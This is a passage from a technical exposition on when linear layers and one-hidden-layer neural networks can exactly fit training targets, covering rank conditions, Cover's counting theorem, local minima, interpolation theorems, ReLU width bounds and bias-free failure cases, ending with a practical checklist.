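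For larger problems, we can calculate the average leftover error if the targets have no preferred direction, for example because their entries are independent with mean zero and equal variance. Choose perpendicular axes so that the first r span the column space. Each of the n axes then carries the same average share of ‖y‖², and the layer can remove only the shares of the first r. The average share left over is therefore

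(n − r)/n.

With n = 100 and r = d = 80, this share is 20%. For normally distributed targets, it varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

Each additional input feature that raises the rank reduces the squared error by another 1/n of ‖y‖² on average, even if the feature consists of random numbers. In the example, 99 features leave 1% of ‖y‖² and 100 leave nothing. For the 50,000 CIFAR10 images described earlier, the rank with a bias is at most 2,353, so for such targets a linear layer would leave at least 95% of ‖y‖² unexplained on average.

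Actual targets usually depend on the inputs, so the leftover share can be much smaller. In the two-sample case, the formula gives an average of 50%, but the targets (1, 1) leave only 10% because they point in nearly the same direction as the inputs (1, 2).

### Activations and extra outputs

An invertible activation changes which targets the layer can fit exactly, but almost all targets still have no exact fit. If σ is smooth and its slope is always positive, the targets that the layer can fit are the vectors σ(Xw), which form a curved surface of dimension r in n-dimensional space. When r is less than n, this surface has no volume either.

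For a logistic unit with inputs 1 and 2, the surface is a curve. The odds y/(1 − y) of a logistic output are eᶻ, so doubling the weighted sum squares the odds. An exact fit therefore requires

y₂/(1 − y₂) = (y₁/(1 − y₁))².

If the first target is 0.8, its odds are 4, so the second target must have odds of 16, which makes it 16/17 ≈ 0.941.

When the targets lie off the surface, the formula X⁺σ⁻¹(y) no longer gives the best weights, because it minimises the error in the weighted sums instead of the error in the outputs. For example, suppose a logistic unit has two samples, both with input 1, and their targets are 0.5 and 0.999. The preimages are 0 and 6.91, and the formula gives their average, 3.45, as the weight. The output is then 0.969 and the loss is 0.111. The best output is the average of the targets, 0.7495, with a loss of 0.062.

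Adding outputs does not make an exact fit easier, because each output is a separate problem with the same inputs, and all of them must be fitted exactly. Chen and Moore call a network underparametrized if it has fewer parameters than target values. For a single layer without bias, with d inputs, q outputs and n samples, this means dq < nq, or d < n. In a network with trained hidden weights, a hidden layer narrower than n can still allow an exact fit, because the hidden weights add parameters.

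### Data that a narrow layer can still fit

Exact fits exist for n > d when the targets satisfy the same relations as the inputs. The clearest case is when a layer of the same form produced the targets, so that y = σ(Xw*) and the weights w* fit any number of samples. If X also has rank d and σ is strictly increasing, w* is the only exact fit, so any d linearly independent samples determine it and the remaining samples add no further constraint.

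This exception generally requires targets without noise and a layer of the same form as the one that produced them. If the targets of a linear layer contain independent noise with variance v, the smallest possible squared error averages (n − r)v, which is above zero however small the noise is. A layer without a bias may also be unable to fit targets produced by a layer with one.

Repeated samples are another exception. Suppose a data set of 100 samples contains ten copies each of ten linearly independent inputs. If all copies of an input have the same label, a linear layer can fit the data exactly whatever the ten labels are, because only ten of the equations are distinct. If two copies of an input have different labels, no function of the input can fit both, so a larger network would not help. The best possible output is then the average label for that input.

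Low-dimensional structure in the inputs lowers r, which adds relations that the targets must satisfy, so it does not by itself make an exact fit possible. It helps if the labels do not depend on the directions in which inputs vary within a class. For example, suppose every input of class A has the form (1, 0, t) and every input of class B has the form (0, 1, t), with t different for each sample. The weights (a, b, 0) then map class A to a and class B to b, for any number of samples. More generally, if the inputs of C classes vary around generic class centres within the same p-dimensional subspace, a linear layer can fit any label for each class when C + p ≤ d. Chen and Moore note that sufficiently deep networks can also fit some clustered data with few parameters.

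If the columns of the label matrix Y are linearly dependent, it is enough to test a set of independent columns that spans the rest, because combinations of their weights fit the other columns. For example, classification targets often have one output per class, equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These outputs add up to 1 on every sample, so a linear layer with a bias that can fit all but one of them can also fit the last.

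### Zero targets and the ReLU cone

A ReLU unit can fit more samples than it has weights if some targets are zero. Consider the inputs 1, −1 and −2 with targets 2, 0 and 0. A linear layer would need w = 2 for the first sample and w = 0 for the others. A ReLU unit with w = 2 has the weighted sums 2, −2 and −4, so it outputs 2, 0 and 0.

If no target is negative, an exact fit only has to satisfy the equation for each positive target and the inequality for each zero target given earlier. In *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, Manurangsi and Reichman (2018) use linear programming to find a w that satisfies them all, or determine that none exists, in polynomial time for any n and d.

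Lim and colleagues describe the same possibilities geometrically with the cone of outputs introduced earlier, which they call the ReLU cone. For a single unit, this cone is the column space of [X, **1**] with every negative entry of every vector replaced by zero. The replacement is linear on any set of vectors whose entries have the same signs, so it can't raise the dimension. It can't lower the dimension either, because vectors near the vector of ones have only positive entries and stay unchanged. The cone therefore has the same dimension as the column space, which is rank [X, **1**].

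The inputs 1, 2 and 3 show what the cone looks like. Here n = 3 and rank [X, **1**] = 2, and the cone consists of three flat pieces:

| Samples that may have positive outputs | Outputs in this piece |
|---|---|
| all three | y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ = 0, with no negative entry |
| 2 and 3 | y₁ = 0 and y₃ ≥ 2y₂ ≥ 0 |
| 1 and 2 | y₃ = 0 and y₁ ≥ 2y₂ ≥ 0 |

For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, a linear layer with a bias can fit the targets (0, 1, 2) but not (0, 1, 3). The ReLU unit can fit both, using w = 2 and b = −3 for (0, 1, 3). Neither can fit (1, 1, 2). The linear layer fails because 1 − 2 + 2 is not zero, which means the three points do not lie on a line. The ReLU unit fails for the same reason, because it is linear wherever its output is positive and all three targets are positive.

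The three pieces still have no volume. In general, if n exceeds rank [X, **1**], the ReLU cone has measure zero, so a unit can't fit generic targets exactly. Exact zeros have probability zero under a continuous distribution, but they are common in data where 0 means "no" or "absent". Lim and colleagues note that the corresponding set for a smooth activation such as the sigmoid is almost never a cone.

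If the linear program has no solution, finding the best inexact fit is much harder. The pseudoinverse gives it directly for a linear layer, but Manurangsi and Reichman proved that the problem is NP-hard for a single ReLU unit, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance unless P = NP. Their proof starts from set cover, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether k sets from a given family together contain every element, and converts it into a training set for a ReLU unit. The unit has one weight for each set and two auxiliary weights. Each element has a sample with target 0, and fitting it requires a sufficiently negative weight for some set containing that element. But each such negative weight adds ε² to the squared error on another sample, so a total squared error of at most kε² is possible exactly when k sets are enough.

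Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) show in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that even approximating the least squared error within a large factor is NP-hard. If the inputs and weights have length at most 1 and the targets lie between −1 and 1, their algorithm can approximate it within a fixed additive error ε. The algorithm takes time polynomial in n and d, multiplied by 2 to a power proportional to 1/ε².

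### Correct classification with up to about 2d samples

To correctly classify samples labeled 1 or −1, a layer only needs to give each output the correct sign. *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) showed that a linear classifier with d adjustable weights can typically separate about 2d randomly labeled samples.

The result comes from counting. Suppose that every set of d or fewer inputs is linearly independent, as is true for generic inputs. Let C(n, d) be the number of ways to label n such inputs so that some weight vector gives every output the correct sign. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one input at a time. Each separable labelling of the first n inputs extends to at least one label for the new input. It extends to both labels if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new input,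 since a slight shift of the hyperplane then puts the input on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so this happens for C(n, d − 1) labellings. Therefore

C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1).

A single input has two labellings, both separable, and repeating the step gives

C(n, d) = 2 Σₖ₌₀^(d−1) (n−1 choose k).

If n ≤ d, the number of separable labellings is 2ⁿ, so every labelling is separable. If n = 2d, exactly half of the 2ⁿ labellings are separable. For example, four generic inputs in two dimensions have 2(1 + 3) = 8 separable labellings out of 16.

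The table compares classification with an exact fit for random labels of 1 and −1 and d = 80.

| Samples n | Labellings that a linear layer can classify correctly | Average share of squared error left by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | over 99.99999% | 20% |
| 120 | 99.99% | 33% |
| 160 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 60% |

With 100 samples, a linear layer can almost always classify every sample correctly, although its best fit leaves a fifth of the squared error.

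Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also gives an equivalent statement about subspaces. The signs of the coordinates divide n-dimensional space into 2ⁿ regions, called orthants, and a generic d-dimensional subspace enters C(n, d) of them. When the subspace is the column space of X, an exact fit requires it to contain y, whereas correct classification only requires it to enter the orthant that contains y. The same report shows that the change at 2d becomes sharp as d grows. For any fixed fraction ε, the probability of separating random labels tends to one for 2d(1 − ε) samples and to zero for 2d(1 + ε).

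Cover's count also shows how much easier zero targets make an exact fit for a ReLU unit. Suppose p of the n targets are positive, with 1 ≤ p ≤ d, and the rest are zero. Fitting the positive targets removes p degrees of freedom from the weights, and each zero target then requires only that the weighted sum not be positive. If the inputs are generic and each zero-target input x is as likely as −x, the probability of an exact fit is the separable fraction for n − p + 1 points in d − p + 1 dimensions. With n = 100, d = 80 and 50 positive targets, this is 94%. The probability falls to one half at n = 2d − p + 1, which is 111 samples here.

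### Local minima of a single neuron

When no exact fit exists, the squared loss of a sigmoid unit can have many local minima, unlike that of a linear layer. Auer and colleagues proved that the loss of a logistic unit can have ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ local minima for n samples in d dimensions, which is ten billion for 100 samples in ten dimensions.

Auer and colleagues' construction relies on saturation. With one weight, a sample with input x and target y has its lowest loss at w = σ⁻¹(y)/x. The loss forms a valley around this point, narrower for larger x, and is almost flat far from it. If the inputs differ enough in size, the other samples' losses barely change across each sample's valley, because the losses for larger inputs are nearly flat there and the losses for smaller inputs change slowly with w. The total loss therefore keeps all n valleys. For d weights, Auer and colleagues give each sample only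 one nonzero input entry. The loss is then a sum of d separate functions, one per weight, each with about n/d minima, and every combination of these is a minimum of the total loss.

All the samples in this construction have the same target, so adding a bias would allow an exact fit, with w = 0 and b = σ⁻¹(y). A different construction gives ⌊n/(2d)⌋ᵈ local minima for a logistic unit with a bias.

None of these examples has an exact fit. When an exact fit exists, the loss never falls along a straight line leading away from it, because each weighted sum changes in only one direction along the line, so a strictly increasing activation never moves an output back towards its target. The loss then has no local minima other than exact fits. This argument does not require rank n, so it applies to any number of samples. For n > d, the existence of an exact fit therefore rules out the bad local minima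 that the rank condition ruled out for n ≤ d.

A ReLU unit, however, can have a poor local minimum even when a nearly exact fit exists. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) gives an example that can be illustrated with inputs ½ and −1 and targets 0.1 and 1. At weight w = −1, the outputs are 0 and 1, and the loss is only 0.005. But w = 0.2 is also a local minimum, with outputs 0.1 and 0 and a loss of ½. Extending the example to d dimensions gives 2ᵈ local minima.

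Changing the loss can remove the problem for a sigmoid unit. Auer and colleagues show that every differentiable, increasing activation has a "matching" loss that is convex in the weights. For the logistic function, this is the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is Σᵢ(σ(zᵢ) − yᵢ)xᵢ, without the factor σ′(zᵢ) that makes the squared loss flat in saturated regions. For targets strictly between 0 and 1, if exact fits exist, they are the minimizers of both losses. Changing the loss therefore affects training but not whether an exact fit exists.

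The exponential count is a worst case, and random data can have far fewer local minima. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, studied units with the squared loss and labels of 0 and 1, where the probability of a 1 is σ(xᵀw₀) for some fixed weights w₀. A logistic unit can't fit such labels exactly. But if the inputs vary in all directions without extreme outliers and n is at least a constant times d log d, the loss has, with high probability, only one local minimum within a ball that contains w₀. Gradient descent started near enough to w₀ converges to this minimum exponentially fast. In the proof, they show that the expected loss has a single minimum and that the gradient and curvature of the training loss are close to those of the expected loss everywhere in the ball.

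Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, removed the logarithm for a broad class of smooth losses with normally distributed inputs. They gave conditions under which the expected number of local minima stops growing exponentially with n once n/d exceeds a constant. All the minima covered by the theorem then have nearly the same training error. They also ran gradient descent from 30 random starting points on each of 30 data sets with d = 200, using a linear model and a loss that levels off for large errors. The runs on a data set ended at the same minimum when n/d was above a threshold that depended on the noise, and at very different weights when it was below.

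## A hidden layer with at least as many units as samples: when it fits any labels, and what defeats it

A single linear layer can fit arbitrary targets on at most d samples, or d + 1 with a bias. A hidden layer removes this limit because the readout acts on the hidden units' outputs instead of the inputs. For fixed hidden weights, a readout without a bias is a linear layer whose data matrix is Φ. It fits the targets Y exactly if some m by q matrix V satisfies ΦV = Y, and it can fit every Y if and only if Φ has rank n. The formula for the minimum-norm solution carries over as well:

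V = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Y.

Φ can have rank n only if the layer has at least n hidden units. A bias in the readout adds a column of ones to Φ, so n − 1 units can be enough. The number of outputs makes no difference, as with a single layer.

The exclusive-or function (XOR) shows what the hidden layer adds. Its inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. The first and last inputs add up to the same vector as the middle two, so the outputs of a linear layer with a bias satisfy y₁ + y₄ = y₂ + y₃. The labels give 0 on the left and 2 on the right, so no linear layer can fit them exactly. Four ReLU units and a readout can fit these labels, or any others on these inputs, as a construction below shows.

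### Either n units are enough or no width is

Each hidden unit contributes one column to Φ, which contains its outputs on the n samples. Suppose we add units one at a time, choosing each unit's weights so that its column lies outside the span of the earlier columns. If we can do this n times, Φ has rank n.

If we get stuck at a rank r below n, the columns of all possible units lie in the same r-dimensional subspace. Some nonzero vector c is perpendicular to this subspace, which means that

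Σᵢ cᵢσ(wᵀxᵢ + b) = 0 for all w and b.

Without a readout bias, the network's output f is a weighted sum of hidden units, so Σᵢ cᵢf(xᵢ) = 0 as well. The network cannot exactly fit labels that violate this relation, even with a million hidden units. A readout bias helps only if the entries of c do not sum to zero.

So for a given activation and set of inputs, either n well-chosen units can fit any labels, or a fixed relation rules out almost all labels, however wide the layer is. This relation plays the same role as the linear relations among the inputs for a single layer.

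### The interpolation theorem

If the hidden units have biases and the activation is continuous, only polynomial activations lead to such a relation among distinct inputs. Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, proved that n hidden units with a continuous, non-polynomial activation can fit any targets on any n distinct inputs. The theorem holds for any input dimension d, even when each input is a single number.

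Sontag wrote in 1990 that it was already known, and easy to prove, that n units can "basically" fit values at any n + 1 points. According to Petersen and Zech, some earlier proofs assumed an activation that tends to 0 at −∞ and to 1 at +∞, which excludes ReLU. Their version allows jumps in the activation, so it also covers step functions. It needs only n − 1 units for n samples because the readout has a bias.

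In *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks*, Constantinescu and Popescu (2024) weaken the assumptions further. The activation only has to be locally integrable and not a polynomial of degree n − 2 or less. For example, a quadratic activation is enough to fit any labels on any three distinct inputs.

Their proof, which refines the one by Pinkus, has four steps:

1. Choose a direction u for which the numbers tᵢ = uᵀxᵢ are all different. Two distinct inputs get the same number only if u is perpendicular to their difference. Each pair of inputs excludes one hyperplane of directions, and finitely many hyperplanes can't fill the space, so a random u works with probability one.
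2. Give every hidden unit a weight vector of the form au, so that its output on sample i is σ(atᵢ + b). Suppose that these units get stuck below rank n. Then some nonzero c satisfies Σᵢ cᵢσ(atᵢ + b) = 0 for all a and b.
3. Differentiate this equation k times with respect to a and set a = 0. The result is σ⁽ᵏ⁾(b) Σᵢ cᵢtᵢᵏ = 0, where σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative. Since σ is not a polynomial of degree n − 2 or less, each k from 0 to n − 1 has some b at which this derivative is not zero. Therefore Σᵢ cᵢtᵢᵏ = 0 for all these k.
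4. It follows that Σᵢ cᵢp(tᵢ) = 0 for every polynomial p of degree at most n − 1. One such polynomial equals 1 at t₁ and 0 at all the other tᵢ, so c₁ = 0. The same argument applies to the other entries, which contradicts the assumption that c is nonzero.

Step 3 requires derivatives, and ReLU has no derivative at zero. Constantinescu and Popescu therefore first average the relation over a small range of biases. This replaces σ with a smooth function, and the relation still holds.

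The bias matters in step 3 because, without it, b is fixed at 0, where some derivatives may vanish. For example, all even derivatives of the hyperbolic tangent are zero at 0, which leads to a failure described below.

Petersen and Zech replace steps 3 and 4 with the universal approximation theorem. By this theorem, wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. If all possible columns lay in a proper subspace, no network could come close to a function whose values on the samples lie outside that subspace, which would contradict the theorem.

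Approximation does not usually guarantee an exact fit. As Petersen and Zech point out, the continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that take a rational value at 0 can approximate every continuous function, but none of them equals √2 at 0. Approximation does guarantee an exact fit for the columns of Φ, because their span is a finite-dimensional subspace and so contains every point that its members approach.

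### Random weights and smooth activations

The theorem shows that suitable hidden weights exist for every set of distinct inputs, but not how common they are. Almost all weights work if the activation σ is real analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, and is not a polynomial. Madden and Thrampoulidis prove in their Theorem 4.4 that Φ then has rank min{m, n} for generic inputs and hidden weights, even without biases. This result covers the logistic sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent.

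The proof uses the determinant of a square block of Φ, which is an analytic function of the inputs and weights. Its Taylor series at zero has at least one nonzero coefficient, so the determinant is not zero everywhere. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero.

The same argument extends the interpolation theorem to random hidden weights and biases. For any n distinct inputs and n hidden units with biases and an analytic, non-polynomial activation, the determinant of Φ is an analytic function of the hidden weights and biases. The interpolation theorem shows that the determinant is nonzero for some choice of them. If we draw them from a continuous distribution, Φ therefore has rank n with probability one, and training the readout alone is enough for an exact fit.

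ReLU is not analytic at zero, and a layer of random ReLU units fails with positive probability. If a unit has no bias and its random weight vector is as likely to be w as −w, the unit is inactive on a given nonzero input with probability 1/2. All m units are inactive on that input with probability 2⁻ᵐ, and Φ then has a row of zeros.

### A triangular construction for ReLU

For ReLU, we can choose the hidden weights by hand so that the readout weights follow one at a time. Take the inputs 0, 1 and 2 and the three units relu(x + 1), relu(x) and relu(x − 1). Their outputs are:

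| Input | relu(x + 1) | relu(x) | relu(x − 1) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The three middle columns form Φ. It is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so its determinant is 1 and its rank is 3. For the labels 1, −1 and 2, the first row gives v₁ = 1. The second row requires 2 + v₂ = −1, so v₂ = −3. The third requires 3 − 6 + v₃ = 2, so v₃ = 5. The network

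relu(x + 1) − 3relu(x) + 5relu(x − 1)

therefore fits all three samples.

Each readout weight is the change in the network's slope where its unit becomes active. The slope is 1 just left of x = 0, −2 between 0 and 1, and 3 after that, so the graph joins the data points with straight lines. Samples that lie close together but have different labels need steep lines. If the third input were 1.001 instead of 2, v₃ would have to be 3,002.

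For inputs with several entries, we first project them onto a direction that maps each input to a different number, as in step 1 of the proof. The direction (1, 2) maps the four XOR inputs to t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. With the units relu(t + 1), relu(t), relu(t − 1) and relu(t − 2), the readout weights for the XOR labels are 0, 1, −1 and −1. The direction (1, 1) would map (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same number. XOR could still be fitted because it gives these two inputs the same label, but labels that differ on them could not.

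Zhang and colleagues used a construction of this type in the paper on random labels described earlier. All hidden units share one direction with d entries, and each unit has its own bias and readout weight. A network with one output therefore needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n distinct inputs. For the 50,000 CIFAR10 images, assuming all are distinct, that comes to 102,352 weights. With ten outputs, each unit has ten readout weights, for a total of 552,352.

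The construction still needs 50,000 hidden units. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, so its near-perfect fit depends on the trained hidden weights, which the next section covers.

### How many random ReLU units are enough

Benson, Damle and Townsend (2020), in *Over-Parametrized Neural Networks as Under-Determined Linear Systems*, give a sufficient width for random hidden weights that never change during training. They assume inputs of length 1, weight vectors drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, and no bias. Their result depends on the n by n matrix H with entries

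Hᵢⱼ = E[σ(xᵢᵀw)σ(xⱼᵀw)],

where E is the average over random w. The matrix ΦΦᵀ/m is the corresponding average over the m units actually drawn, so it approaches H as the width grows. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of H, and let C be a bound on |σ(z)| for z between −1 and 1. If λ is above zero and

m ≥ 10nC² ln(2n/δ)/λ,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the smallest eigenvalue of ΦΦᵀ/m exceeds λ/2. In that case Φ has rank n and the readout can fit any labels.

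For example, with ten perpendicular inputs in ten dimensions and ReLU units (for which C = 1), the diagonal entries of H are 1/20 and the others are 1/(20π), so λ = (1 − 1/π)/20 ≈ 0.034. For a failure probability of 1%, the bound requires about 22,300 units. Far fewer are enough for rank 10. Because the inputs are perpendicular, each unit is active on each sample independently with probability ½. With 20 units, the main risk is that all of them are inactive on some sample, which happens about once in 100,000 draws. The bound is higher partly because it also keeps Φ away from singular matrices, which limits the size of the readout weights.

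Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026), in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements*, ask only for rank n and obtain a much smaller width. They assume normally distributed hidden weights, no bias, and an angle between θ and π − θ for every pair of inputs. For ReLU, leaky ReLU, step functions and powers of ReLU, Φ then has rank n with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (A/θ) max{n, ln(1/δ)},

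where A is a constant that does not depend on the data. The input dimension does not appear. For units that output only the sign of their weighted sum, the best earlier guarantee for general input dimensions grew exponentially with n.

The proof adds random units one at a time, each contributing a column of activations. If the columns so far don't span the full space, some nonzero c is perpendicular to all of them, and a new unit with weights w raises the rank if Σᵢ cᵢσ(wᵀxᵢ) is not zero. Each sample with cᵢ ≠ 0 defines a hyperplane of weight vectors, wᵀxᵢ = 0, across which the unit's input for that sample changes sign. For ReLU, Σᵢ cᵢσ(wᵀxᵢ) is a linear function of w on either side of such a hyperplane, but crossing it adds or removes the term cᵢwᵀxᵢ, so the sum can't be zero throughout both regions.

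Becchetti and colleagues compare a random w with a slightly shifted copy, scaled so that both have the same distribution. With probability at least θ/(2π), the shift crosses exactly one of the hyperplanes. When it does, at least one of the two vectors gives a nonzero sum. Because the two vectors have the same distribution, a single random unit raises the rank with probability at least θ/(4π).

With this probability, raising the rank by one takes at most 4π/θ units on average, so reaching rank n takes at most 4πn/θ on average. For the ten perpendicular inputs, where θ = π/2, this bound is 80 units.

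A random sign unit gives two inputs at angle θ different signs with probability θ/π, so a smaller angle requires more units to separate them. If no unit does, their rows in Φ are identical. At an angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, it takes 143 sign units to separate the inputs with 99% probability.

### Equal inputs with different labels

If two equal inputs have different labels, adding hidden units can't make the network fit both, because equal inputs always give identical rows of Φ. Suppose a data set contains the same photograph twice, labeled "cat" once and "dog" once, and the network has one output per class. The best outputs are ½ for both classes, which leaves a squared error of ½ on each copy. Each such pair adds ½ to the lowest possible loss L.

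Preprocessing can create duplicate inputs. Dividing each input by its length turns (1, 2) and (2, 4) into the same vector, and removing a column from a table can make two different records identical. The search for duplicates should therefore use the preprocessed inputs.

Duplicates with matching labels remain harmless, and only the number of distinct inputs counts towards the required width.

### Polynomial activations

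If the activation is a polynomial, every unit's output is a polynomial in the inputs, and the rank of Φ can't exceed the number of available monomials. With two inputs and σ(z) = z², a unit computes (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)², which is a combination of

1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂².

The readout can only form linear combinations of these six functions. Φ is the product of an n by 6 matrix of monomials and a 6 by m matrix of coefficients, so its rank is at most 6, however wide the layer is. The network's outputs at any seven samples in the plane therefore satisfy a fixed linear relation.

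In the simplest case, with a single input variable x, a quadratic activation gives only the three monomials 1, x and x². Every quadratic function satisfies f(0) − 3f(1) + 3f(2) − f(3) = 0. The labels 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 violate this equation, so no number of quadratic units can fit them.

For a polynomial of degree K in d variables, the cap is the binomial coefficient (d + K choose K). A quadratic in ten variables has one constant, ten linear terms and 55 terms of degree 2, which makes 66. Madden and Thrampoulidis prove that, for generic data, the rank equals the smallest of m, n and the number of monomials. Without a bias, only monomials whose degrees appear in σ count. For σ(z) = z², this lowers the cap to 3 in two variables and 55 in ten.

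Structure in the data can lower the cap further. If all entries are 0 or 1, then xⱼ² = xⱼ, so the squares duplicate the linear terms. A quadratic with a bias then has at most four independent monomials in two variables and 56 in ten. If instead every input vector has length 1, its squared entries sum to 1, so there is one fewer independent monomial.

In high dimensions the cap is often too large to matter. Madden and Thrampoulidis give the example of σ(z) = z³ with 100 input dimensions, where there are 171,700 monomials, enough for 100,000 generic samples. The cap is most likely to prevent an exact fit when d and K are small and n is large.

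Adding layers raises the degree. Constantinescu and Popescu use this to show that sufficiently deep networks can fit any distinct inputs with any non-affine activation (one not of the form az + b). Each additional quadratic layer doubles the degree, so ten hidden layers reach degree 1,024. Their argument requires degree n − 1 for n samples, so ten layers are enough for up to 1,025 samples if each hidden layer has as many units as there are samples.

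### ReLU without a bias on the corners of a cube

The interpolation theorem assumes that each hidden unit has a bias, but many theoretical papers leave it out. Benson and colleagues found eight well-separated inputs for which bias-free ReLU networks of any width cannot fit some sets of labels. The inputs are the corners of a cube centred at the origin, (±1, ±1, ±1), scaled to length 1.

Give each corner the coefficient c equal to the product of its three entries, so that four corners have c = 1 and four have c = −1. Opposite corners x and −x have opposite coefficients. For any weight vector w, each such pair contributes

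relu(wᵀx) − relu(−wᵀx) = wᵀx,

because relu(t) − relu(−t) = t for every number t. Adding the four pairs gives wᵀ multiplied by the sum of the corners with c = 1. These are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and their sum is zero. The relation Σᵢ cᵢrelu(wᵀxᵢ) = 0 therefore holds for all w, and Φ has rank at most 7.

Of the 256 ways to label the corners with 1 and −1, only the 70 that agree with c on exactly four corners satisfy the relation. The worst labels are those equal to c. They are perpendicular to every possible column of Φ, so the best network outputs zero on all eight corners, and the lowest loss is 4. The network also can't classify all eight corners correctly under these labels, because if every output had the correct sign, every term of Σᵢ cᵢf(xᵢ) would be positive, and the sum could not be zero.

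A readout bias does not help, because the entries of c add up to zero. Hidden biases do. With s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the network

relu(s + 3) − 2relu(s + 1) + 2relu(s − 1) − 1

fits the labels c exactly on all eight corners. Three units with biases can therefore do what no number of units without hidden biases can.

Adding more samples does not remove the relation. Benson and colleagues added 92 random points on the sphere to the eight corners and drew the hidden weights 100 times at each width. ΦΦᵀ was numerically singular at every width they tried.

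The width bound of Becchetti and colleagues requires all angles between inputs to be at most π − θ, which excludes opposite inputs, so the cube does not contradict it. Opposite inputs x and −x share a hyperplane, because wᵀx and −wᵀx change sign together, and their contributions to the change in the sum can cancel.

This argument also gives an exact test for distinct inputs of length 1. A fixed relation can involve only opposite pairs, with opposite coefficients within each pair, because no other samples share a hyperplane. The relation then reduces to a linear relation among one input from each pair, so bias-free ReLU units fail if and only if those inputs are linearly dependent. The cube has four opposite pairs in three dimensions, so four inputs, one from each pair, must be dependent. In the plane, three pairs are enough to cause failure, such as the six corners of a regular hexagon.

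If the inputs vary in length, a zero input or two inputs that are positive multiples of each other can also prevent an exact fit. A ReLU network with no biases, including in the readout, outputs 0 at the zero input, and doubling an input doubles the output. For example, it can't fit the inputs 1 and 2 with equal nonzero labels.

Other activations have similar identities. The table shows the relations they impose on a network f without any biases.

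| Activation | Identity | Relation for every input x |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic tangent | σ(t) + σ(−t) = 0 | f(x) + f(−x) = 0 |
| Logistic sigmoid | σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1 | f(x) + f(−x) is the same for all x |
| ReLU, and the smooth variant swish, t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | σ(t) − σ(−t) = t | f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x |

A layer of hyperbolic tangent units cannot fit a pair of opposite inputs, x and −x, that have the same nonzero label. A layer of logistic sigmoid units cannot fit two pairs of opposite inputs if the labels in one pair add up to a different total than the labels in the other.

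Any activation is the sum of an even part, (σ(t) + σ(−t))/2, and an odd part, (σ(t) − σ(−t))/2. For each activation in the table, one of these parts is a polynomial. Benson and colleagues prove that if neither part is a polynomial and σ does not change arbitrarily fast, then H has no zero eigenvalue for any distinct inputs of length 1 in three or more dimensions. Enough random units then fit any labels without a bias. The simplest activation they propose with this property for three input dimensions equals (1 − √(1 − z))² for z between 0 and 1 and zero for negative z, with weight vectors of length 1 to keep z from exceeding 1. Adding a hidden bias to a layer with a standard activation is easier than replacing the activation.

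### A low-rank readout with several outputs

Even if Φ has rank n, a restricted readout can prevent an exact fit. To save memory, designers sometimes write a large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones, which limits its rank to some r. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal Plus Low-Rank Neural Networks*, point out that the outputs of a network with such a readout and a bias all lie in an affine subspace (a line, plane or similar flat set that need not pass through the origin) of dimension at most r. If no such subspace contains all the targets, no exact fit exists at any width.

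For three classes with targets (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), a readout of rank 1 can produce only points on a line, but the three targets are the corners of a triangle. Ten classes need rank 9 with a readout bias and rank 10 without one. If Φ has rank n, a readout of the required rank is also enough, because the readout Φ⁺Y fits the targets exactly and has the same rank as Y. With a bias, we first subtract it from every row of Y.

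CIFAR10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. A readout of rank r with a bias therefore leaves a squared error of at least 5,000(9 − r) for r up to 9, however wide the hidden layer is. For r = 2 the error is at least 35,000, but a network can classify every image correctly. For example, it can assign the classes ten equally spaced directions in a plane, map each image to the direction of its class, and score each class by the inner product with its direction. The correct class then has the largest output.

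Limiting the rank of the hidden weight matrix causes no such problem. In the triangular construction, all hidden units share one direction, so their weight matrix has rank 1. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that, with common activations, rank 1 is enough to fit any scalar targets on distinct inputs, and vector targets too if the readout is unrestricted.

The rank limit applies to a different matrix in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that adds a trainable low-rank matrix to a fixed one. If the readout is a fixed matrix V₀ plus a trainable change of rank at most r, an exact fit requires Y − ΦV₀ to have rank r or less.

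### Checklist

1. **Hidden width.** Compare m with the number of distinct inputs. A readout bias saves one unit. If m is smaller, the readout alone can't fit all labels, and the hidden weights have to contribute.
2. **Duplicates.** Sort the inputs after preprocessing and compare the labels of identical rows.
3. **Activation.** For a polynomial of degree K, compare the number of distinct inputs with (d + K choose K).
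4. **Hidden bias.** If there is none, look for zero inputs and for inputs on the same line through the origin.
5. **Readout.** If it is a product of thin matrices, compare its rank with the dimension of the targets.
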